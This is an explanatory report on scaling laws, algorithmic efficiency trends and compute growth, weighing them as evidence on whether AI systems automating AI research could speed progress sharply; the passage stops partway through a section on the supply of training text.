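# Scaling laws and algorithmic efficiency trends as evidence on fast AI growth from self-improvement

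## The question and the evidence that bears on it

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts an AI model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. An algorithmic efficiency trend measures how quickly researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less computing power. Forecasters combine the two to judge what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Progress might speed up sharply because better AI would do better research, or the speed-up might fade because new ideas get harder to find and experiments need scarce computer chips.

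AI systems have already begun to take over some of the work of building AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company, which makes the Claude models, wrote the code themselves in 2021–2023, pasted in short snippets from chatbots in 2023–2025, and then let coding agents write entire files. AI systems' share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, a figure that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* However, this share doesn't measure how much AI systems contribute to progress. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda. Development does seem to have sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged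 in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Training, compute and efficiency

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the main stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) in a piece of text. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over a huge body of text, this lowers the model's average error, which researchers call the loss. Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training. In mathematics and coding, for example, the model generates many attempts at a problem,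 and the program reinforces whatever led to the successful ones.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. It grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data, since every token has to pass through the model. Developers also use compute to run finished models (inference) and to test ideas in experiments (research compute). A laboratory staffed entirely by AI systems would still need research compute.

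Performance can also improve with no extra compute, if researchers find a better architecture or cleaner data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability, so a 3x gain means reaching that level with a third of the compute. In its simplest illustration, the training compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. GPT-2's loss is now very easy to match, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller account would also consider what models can do and whether the gains are the same for large and small models.

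Effective compute combines the two sources of progress by multiplying training compute by the algorithmic efficiency gained since some reference date. If a developer uses 4 times as many operations as last year, with methods that are 3 times as efficient, effective compute has grown 12-fold. This calculation is reliable only if the 3x gain holds at every scale, and the gains from some innovations vary with scale. For example, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute.

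### The feedback loop

Efficiency gains come from research, and AI systems can increasingly do research. Chan and colleagues describe the resulting loop, in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce and that workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Research can enlarge the workforce by reducing the compute needed to run a model, so that the same chips can run more copies, or by making training more efficient, so that the same chips can produce a more capable model.

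People take the loop seriously because such a workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI system with expert-level research ability would need about as much compute to run as today's systems do, and it could be far too high if expert work needs much longer chains of reasoning.

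The software part of the loop can run quickly because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. This is why there is interest in a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress from better software alone, on a fixed stock of hardware. There is also a slower loop, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output finances more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with this loop.

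Several things work against fast growth. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. Progress also requires compute for experiments and data for training. Some tasks may stay hard to automate, and even very capable researchers have to wait for a three-month training run to finish.

"Recursive self-improvement" is the usual name for the loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more, but the term causes confusion because people use it in different senses. In a note for METR, two economists point out that some people apply it to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human involvement. The broad sense is safer because it leaves open how strong the feedback is, which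 is what the argument is about. "Intelligence explosion" is also used in different senses. Chan and colleagues mean years of progress compressed into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues mean a mathematical extreme in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

### Good, Yudkowsky and Hanson

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often cited as 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

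The weak point in Good's claim is that a machine that can design a better machine might manage only a slightly better one, and the next improvement might be smaller still. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) therefore turned the claim into a question about returns: how much further improvement does an AI system get from reinvesting its improvements?

Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The key quantity was k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron gives rise to. If k is below 1, the chain reaction dies out. One initial neutron then leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9. If k is above 1, the sum has no limit. Fermi ran the reactor at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The doubling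 was that slow only because a small fraction of neutrons arrive late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting them, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, but two points carry over. Feedback below the threshold amplifies progress by a limited amount, and above the threshold the speed of growth depends heavily on how long each round of feedback takes.

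He then set out three stances on what k might be for AI:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain takes exponentially more effort, so that work w yields an improvement of only log(w). With logarithms to base 10, a thousand units of work yield 3 units of improvement. Reinvesting those raises the yield to 3.001, and the process is practically over.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while clever people reinvested their discoveries. AI speeds this up gradually, and no single system dominates.
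- **Explosion (k well above 1).** Humans have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in faster or larger brains. An AI system could, so human growth curves are a poor guide to its own.

Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description. The two had debated the matter online in late 2008, and Hanson has continued to argue his side since. He argues against what he calls a local explosion. In a passage reproduced in Muehlhauser's (2016) *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, he describes a small team with globally tiny resources that finds one big innovation in AI architecture and rapidly pulls ahead. Hanson finds this implausible because he thinks intelligence is fragmented, like an economy. He told Open Philanthropy (2016) that Google's advances in software gave it a large advantage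 in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that even an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things robustly in complicated surroundings.

Hanson has forecast fast growth too. Yudkowsky cites a forecast of his in which the world economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. But Hanson doubts that one project could outpace everyone else. He pictured that project as tiny, which is now out of date because the companies trying to automate AI research are large. Trends in compute and efficiency are mainly evidence about how fast the field as a whole can move, and much less about whether one developer could leave the others behind.

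### A trend, an acceleration and a jump

"AI is taking off" can describe progress that is fast and steady, progress that is getting faster, or progress that jumped once and then returned to its old pace. All three can look explosive on an ordinary chart. They look different on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. The following invented figures for effective compute show how.

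| Year | Steady trend (10x every year) | Accelerating trend (10x, 20x, 40x, 80x) | Jump (10x a year, with one extra 10x in year 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 640,000 | 100,000 |

On a logarithmic chart, the steady trend is a straight line, the accelerating trend curves upward, and the jump is a step between two parallel lines. The accelerating and jumping series are almost equal in year 3, and they become clearly distinguishable only with another year of data. Real data are noisier and can mix these patterns. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves on four measures of capability, and on three of them a one-off jump followed by a steeper line fit best.

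The shape of a trend line is not enough to identify its cause. Progress can follow a straight line even if AI is helping a lot, as long as that help only offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. An upward curve may be due only to companies buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore focus on *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

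Their test is how the rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency responds to the level already reached, A. If a 1% higher A leads to 1% more improvement per year, the percentage growth rate stays constant and the chart shows a straight line. If it leads to 1.2% more, each doubling of A takes about 13% less time than the one before. If it leads to 0.8% more, each doubling takes about 15% longer, so progress continues but slows in percentage terms. This threshold is stricter than Yudkowsky's, because a reactor with k fixed at 1.0006 meets his but grows only exponentially, which appears as a straight line.

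Even a real acceleration may be short. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at some parts of the work than at others. Suppose AI systems are very good at optimising the low-level code that keeps chips busy. If that code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double the speed, and further progress then depends on the parts of the work that AI was not improving.

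### The chain of questions

No single measurement settles which outcome is likeliest. The inference runs through eight questions, and most of them need the answers to earlier ones.

1. **What does more compute buy?** A scaling law gives the fall in error to expect from a larger model, more data and more training compute.
2. **How fast have compute and data grown?** Analysts have to know how much of past progress developers bought with larger inputs.
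3. **How fast has algorithmic efficiency grown?** This is the progress that the growth of inputs does not explain.
4. **Do the efficiency gains depend on scale?** If many of them appear only in ever larger training runs, research on a fixed stock of chips will find fewer.
5. **Does research effort pay for itself?** Better software has to add research capacity faster than ideas get harder to find, a condition usually written r > 1.
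6. **Would research compute hold progress back?** Millions of AI researchers may achieve little if they have to queue for the same chips.
7. **How large would the speed-up be, and how long would it last?** Two models can agree that progress accelerates and still differ over whether it doubles or grows a hundredfold.
8. **Is it visible yet?** If feedback is already strong, public measures of capability or companies' internal records should show some trace of it.

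An error in one step of this chain carries into the later steps. For the developer whose effective compute grew 12-fold, the estimate was 4x from compute and 3x from efficiency. If compute actually grew only 3x, efficiency must have grown 4x, which is 2 doublings instead of 1.6. The same research effort would then appear to have produced about a quarter more doublings, and a difference of that size may determine whether a forecast shows growth accelerating.

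### Why past trends are indirect evidence

Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance that his pile would go critical between layers 56 and 57 of its uranium bricks. Yudkowsky remarks that if Fermi had instead relied on the neutron count continuing to behave as before, he would have endangered students at the University of Chicago. Nobody understands AI research as well as Fermi understood uranium, so forecasters rely on extending graphs of past trends, which come from years that differ from the situation in question in two important ways.

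The record shows what happened when laboratories added human researchers, and a forecast has to assume that adding AI systems works in a similar way. It may work less well, since even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one brilliant one. But AI systems that became more capable as well as more numerous could achieve more than their numbers alone would suggest. The growth models come from economics, where researchers have checked them against growth of a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would mean far higher rates, and at those rates the need to solve some problems in sequence might start to limit growth.

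Compute also grew rapidly throughout, whereas in a software intelligence explosion, by definition, it grows little or not at all. Chan and colleagues warn that when software and compute improve together, an analyst can credit software with gains that only larger training runs made possible. This would make research look more productive than it would be on a fixed stock of chips, and so bias the evidence towards fast growth.

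Other gaps bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates of the returns to research cover pretraining but leave out post-training and the tools built around a model, both of which have added a lot to what models can do. They also measure the compute needed to train a model, although the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends more directly on the compute needed to run one. It is hard to say which of these biases is larger.

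Better evidence exists in principle, mostly inside the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to see how fast algorithmic efficiency grows within each laboratory, how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting from frontier laboratories on how much of their research AI does, or on how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI-generated ideas.

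## Fitting a scaling law and reading what it predicts

A developer can usually afford to train a model of record size only once. Scaling laws help to plan that run. Researchers train many smaller models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend the curve to the larger budget. Forecasters of self-improvement use the same curves to estimate how much a model improves as effective compute grows.

### From 400 models to one formula

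*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) fitted the best-known scaling law. In one experiment, the team fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token (2 to make the prediction and 4 to work out how to adjust the parameters), so compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. On a fixed budget, a larger model therefore trains on fewer tokens. At each budget, the smallest and largest models finished with a higher loss than those in between.

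Together with other runs, this gave the team over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. A program then searched for the five constants that best reproduced the final losses in this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of 10%.
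- E = 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict text.
- A/N^α, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34, is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. Doubling N cuts it by 21%.
- B/D^β, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Doubling D cuts it by 18%.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their analysis on the compute budget of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. That budget, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine budgets. They extrapolated that the best model size for it was 40 to 70 billion parameters, so they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tasks. This is a good result for such a long extrapolation, although it is based on only two comparable runs at this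 scale.

### Why the earlier advice was wrong

Gopher's balance of model size and training data followed the prevailing advice from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). That paper showed that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. It also concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should use a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent near 0.5, which means multiplying both model size and data by about 3.2.

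Hoffmann's team blamed the discrepancy on how Kaplan's team had lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by repeating the older procedure and correcting it one step at a time. They found that the learning-rate decay made little difference. The uncorrected procedure gave an exponent of 0.84, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before making an adjustment. Counting the computation in the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate gradually rises, lowered it to 0.60, and tuning the batch size and other settings for each model size lowered it to 0.50.

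These mistakes affected the smallest models most, which changed the slope of the whole line. The last layer, for example, accounts for about 90% of the computation in the smallest models but only 10% in the larger ones. The error in the slope wasted more compute as developers extended the line to larger models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to Chinchilla's advice reduces the compute needed 1.75-fold for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4-fold for one the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

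Chinchilla's published constants were wrong too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research institute Epoch AI, recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the original charts and refitted the formula. The published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla had used 20. Its confidence interval for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team confirmed the main cause: the fitting program had averaged errors where it should have summed them, and had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse still. The corrected formula is

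L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

and it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla itself. The exponents have standard errors of about 0.02, but B is very uncertain (2085, give or take 1293).

The central advice to grow models and data together still holds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that discrepancies of up to 15% in the recorded model sizes barely affect it. The exact ratio is less certain. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) puts the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 or 73 billion parameters, depending on the training text and the fitting method. The formula may also change. On one collection of training runs, the alternative in *Skaling* (2026) cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds.

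Developers also have a good reason to ignore the ratio. The ratio minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on far more text is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. That saving would matter a great deal to a company that wants to run millions of AI researchers.

### What ten times the compute buys

If a developer splits each compute budget optimally between N and D, the loss above E is proportional to C^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β). With the corrected constants, γ is 0.348 × 0.366 / 0.714, or about 0.178. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 34% of the loss above E (10^−0.178 ≈ 0.66), and a thousand times the compute removes about 71%. The table starts from 10^21 FLOP to keep the calculation close to the range that Hoffmann's team tested.

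| Training compute (FLOP) | Best model size | Tokens | Loss above E | Total loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.8 billion | 60 billion | 0.49 | 2.31 | 10.0% |
| 10^22 (10x) | 9.0 billion | 184 billion | 0.32 | 2.14 | 11.8% |
| 10^24 (1,000x) | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.14 | 1.96 | 14.1% |

The total loss falls by only 7% for the tenfold increase and 15% for the thousandfold one. With the originally published constants, the loss above E would fall by 30% and 66%, so the correction matters less here than for the ratio of data to parameters.

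### The scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord says the returns to scaling compute are terrible. He starts from Kaplan's estimate that loss falls as C^−0.050, where C is compute. If accuracy is the inverse of loss, compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 70 times the compute of their predecessor for one perceptible step. Ord thinks better algorithms don't remove the problem. A 3x efficiency gain cuts the compute needed for every step to a third, but each step still needs the same multiple of the compute used for the one before, unless an innovation changes the exponent.

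The figure of a million depends on what counts as error. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so it implies that more compute could eventually eliminate even the loss due to the unpredictability of text. If only the loss above E counts, halving it takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 50, times the compute. That is still a large increase, and the next halving takes another factor of 50.

Inputs that grow exponentially increase by a given multiple in a fixed time. Ord cites estimates from Epoch AI that training compute has grown 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3x, or 12x together. At that rate, a 50x increase takes about 19 months. With a fixed stock of chips and efficiency still growing 3x a year, it would take about three and a half years. AI researchers in a software intelligence explosion would therefore have to more than double the pace of efficiency progress, measured in doublings per year,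 to keep loss falling as fast as before.

The main reply to Ord is that people value models for what they can do, and a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in useful ability. For example, Chinchilla and Gopher used the same compute, and Chinchilla's loss on a standard sample of web pages was only 3.5% lower. But on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, which is about a fifth fewer mistakes. Ord accepts that real-world impact may scale much better than the technical measures.

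We can't tell from the scaling law how much a given fall in loss improves a model's abilities. Researchers have tried to fit scaling laws directly to task scores, but *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes these as noisier and less reliable than those for loss.

### Emergent abilities

Scores on some tasks stay flat as training compute grows, then rise sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until one trained with 2 × 10^22 FLOP did far better.

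Experts can misread flat scores. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance after training with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with about eight times the compute and no major architectural change.

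In 2023, Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p scores p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) shows with the same kind of calculation that longer answers produce sharper jumps. Quanta Magazine reported that when the Stanford team gave partial credit for correct digits in addition problems, the improvement became gradual.

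Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They measured loss on six of their tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were still flat. But they also saw jumps on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right, and they noted that a smooth loss curve doesn't show at what scale the score will start to rise sharply.

Later experiments suggest that some jumps in performance are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on MMLU began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when measured by the probability assigned to the correct answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting point. On an addition task, their scores formed two clusters, even under a continuous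 metric. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases.

A loss curve can be smooth even when a model's skills improve in real jumps. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly, and that the sum of these small jumps looks smooth.

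Forecasts of self-improvement have to allow for sudden jumps in performance whichever side is right about the metric, because a research project, like a very long answer, requires many steps to be right. Suppose a project has 500 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An AI system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 0.7% of such projects, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 61%. Real systems can notice and repair mistakes, which reduces the effect. Still, AI systems could go from nearly useless to useful at a kind of research while their per-step reliability improves at its usual pace. A sudden rise on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that AI progress as a whole has accelerated, which is one reason to prefer capability indices that pool many benchmarks.

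### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

Everything so far concerns pretraining. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of post-training that reinforces whatever led to successful attempts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on finding out how it scales. They trained mostly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and tested it regularly on 1,000 problems they had held back. An S-shaped curve fitted the results better than a power law:

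R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is its starting value, and R_max is the ceiling that R approaches as RL compute C grows. C_mid is the compute at which R is halfway from R₀ to R_max, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. When s is about 2, as in the team's best recipe, R has made 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times, so further RL compute raises R very little.

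The ceiling depends on the method. One fix to numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe, though many other popular changes mainly affected how quickly the model approached it. Some methods that looked better at small budgets had lower ceilings and performed worse at large ones. Letting the model write longer chains of reasoning slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the small model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

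The curve describes one model trained on one set of problems, so it doesn't show that RL in general has reached its limit. But it suggests that adding RL compute alone would bring a developer limited gains, and that further progress would need better methods or larger models. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips could still look for better methods, but they would be much less able to train larger models.

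RL compute has also grown at a rate that can't last. Khatri and colleagues report more than a tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used only 3.75% as much compute for the RL stage of its R1-Zero model as for pretraining. From that starting point, a tenfold increase in RL compute adds about a third to total training compute, but a second tenfold increase would more than triple the total. A period of fast gains from scaling up RL while it still uses little compute could therefore look like the start of an acceleration but turn out to be a single jump.

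A ceiling on RL performance is hard to detect in advance. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, which has no ceiling. Both fit the data almost perfectly, because the plateau usually appears only at budgets that most RL training never reaches. Both curves predicted results reliably up to about twice the fitted compute in mathematics, and less reliably in coding and planning. Khatri's team also extrapolated by a factor of two to three. Hoffmann's team tested its pretraining predictions at nearly 200 times the largest of its nine budgets. Forecasts of what a hundredfold increase in compute would bring therefore have far less evidence behind them for RL than for pretraining.

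## Measuring how fast compute and data have grown

To measure how much algorithms have improved, analysts first have to subtract the progress that came from more compute and data. Most leading developers no longer publish how much of either they use, so outsiders estimate the amounts from financial reports, news leaks and satellite photographs of data centres.

### Estimating training compute from outside

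Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of models, describes two main procedures for estimating training compute. One is used when a developer has published a model's size and training data. Analysts assume about 6 operations per parameter per token and multiply by the number of passes through the data. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, analysts count only the parameters used.

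When size and data are secret, analysts multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chip's top speed and the utilisation (the share of that speed that the chips actually reach, typically 30–50% in large runs). Take GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI puts its training cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and the length of the run at 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. With the geometric middle of both ranges and 40% utilisation, the estimate is

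63,000 chips × 122 days × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

Using the lowest value for every input gives 0.9 × 10^26 and using the highest gives 7 × 10^26, so the estimate could be off by nearly a factor of three either way. This much uncertainty is normal. Epoch AI gives even its most reliable entries a 90% confidence interval of a factor of 3 in each direction, and its most speculative ones, including GPT-4, a factor of 31.

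When analysts don't know what chips or how many tokens a model was trained on, Epoch AI infers its training compute from its benchmark scores, based on how scores relate to compute among similar models. Anyone measuring algorithmic efficiency has to leave these estimates out, because each one already depends on an assumption about how efficient the model's algorithms are.

Errors of this size have little effect on estimates of long-run growth. The training compute of the top models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, or 5x a year. If the estimate at one end of that period were wrong by a factor of three, the true rate would be about 4x or 6x a year. But over a single year, the same error could turn 5x into 15x or into less than 2x. Outside estimates of training compute are therefore of little use for spotting a recent change in the growth rate.

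### How fast compute, chips and spending grow

Most of the rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November). Two figures come from other Epoch AI work: the OpenAI figure is from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the figure for the length of training runs is from a separate analysis.

| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5x | since 2020 |
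| Cost of training them | 3.5x | recent trend |
| Length of their training runs | 1.4x | since 2020 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | since 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | since 2024 |
| OpenAI's total computing power | about 4x | 2023–2025 |

Spending and chip prices roughly account for the growth in training compute. With 3.5 times the money and 1.49 times the performance per dollar, a developer gets 5.2 times the compute. Measured in doublings, about three quarters of the growth came from spending more and a quarter from better chips. The spending and price figures don't cover exactly the same periods, but the growth clearly depends on budgets continuing to multiply.

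The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million American homes, takes about two years to build.

Public estimates of training compute for individual models are sparse from 2025 onwards. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. As of October 2026, no public estimate appears to exist for any closed frontier model released that year. The 5x trend may well have continued, but most of the evidence for it is older.

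The best models also don't always have the most training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Growth of 5x a year would have increased training compute more than 50-fold over that period.

### Training, experiments and customers

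The final training run, which produces the released model, uses only a small part of a developer's compute. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute: $1.8 billion to run models for users and $5 billion for research and development. Only about $0.5 billion of the research and development spending went to final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. These figures rely partly on projections that OpenAI showed to investors before the year ended, and on an assumption about how OpenAI spreads research costs over time.

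Two Chinese developers had to disclose their research spending when they went public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used those disclosures to estimate the share of research and development compute that went into final training runs.

| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
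| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain because about 40% of its estimated training compute comes from one video model, whose estimate has a wide error range. The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, so they probably make up a smaller share of operations than of spending.

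In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users. Only a coarser figure is available for Anthropic, which spent about $4.1 billion of its $9.7 billion in total expenses that year on training models, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI.

Final training runs alone can be a misleading measure of how much compute a developer uses. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Experiments, which also used compute, contributed to GPT-5's improvement, so comparing only the two training runs would credit too much of the gain to algorithms.

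### What pretraining figures leave out

Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then developers learned to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, though the reduction varies by benchmark. In its example, a developer who spends $2 million on post-training can use these methods to cut pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million and get the same performance.

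Only part of this apparent tenfold gain comes from algorithmic efficiency, because a reasoning model also uses more compute every time it answers, which no measure of training compute includes. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares scaling RL training with scaling run-time compute, using OpenAI's published benchmark results. Matching the gain from 100 times more run-time compute typically took 10,000 times more RL compute. Developers could make such large increases only because RL started from very little compute, so Ord expects most future gains from reasoning to require longer answers that use more compute. That would also lower the estimate of how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run.

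RL compute is hard to measure even for DeepSeek, which publishes far more than most developers. Epoch AI estimated that the RL stage of DeepSeek's R1 used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of its pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues gave 3.75% for the closely related R1-Zero. The totals for some other models leave out compute that went into the models they learned from. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% of its base model's pretraining compute for RL, but it had first been trained on reasoning chains written by R1.

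### The supply of text

If developers follow Hoffmann's advice to grow models and data at the same rate, 5 times the compute requires about 2.2 times the text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), later updated with figures for 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues asked how long the internet could meet this demand.

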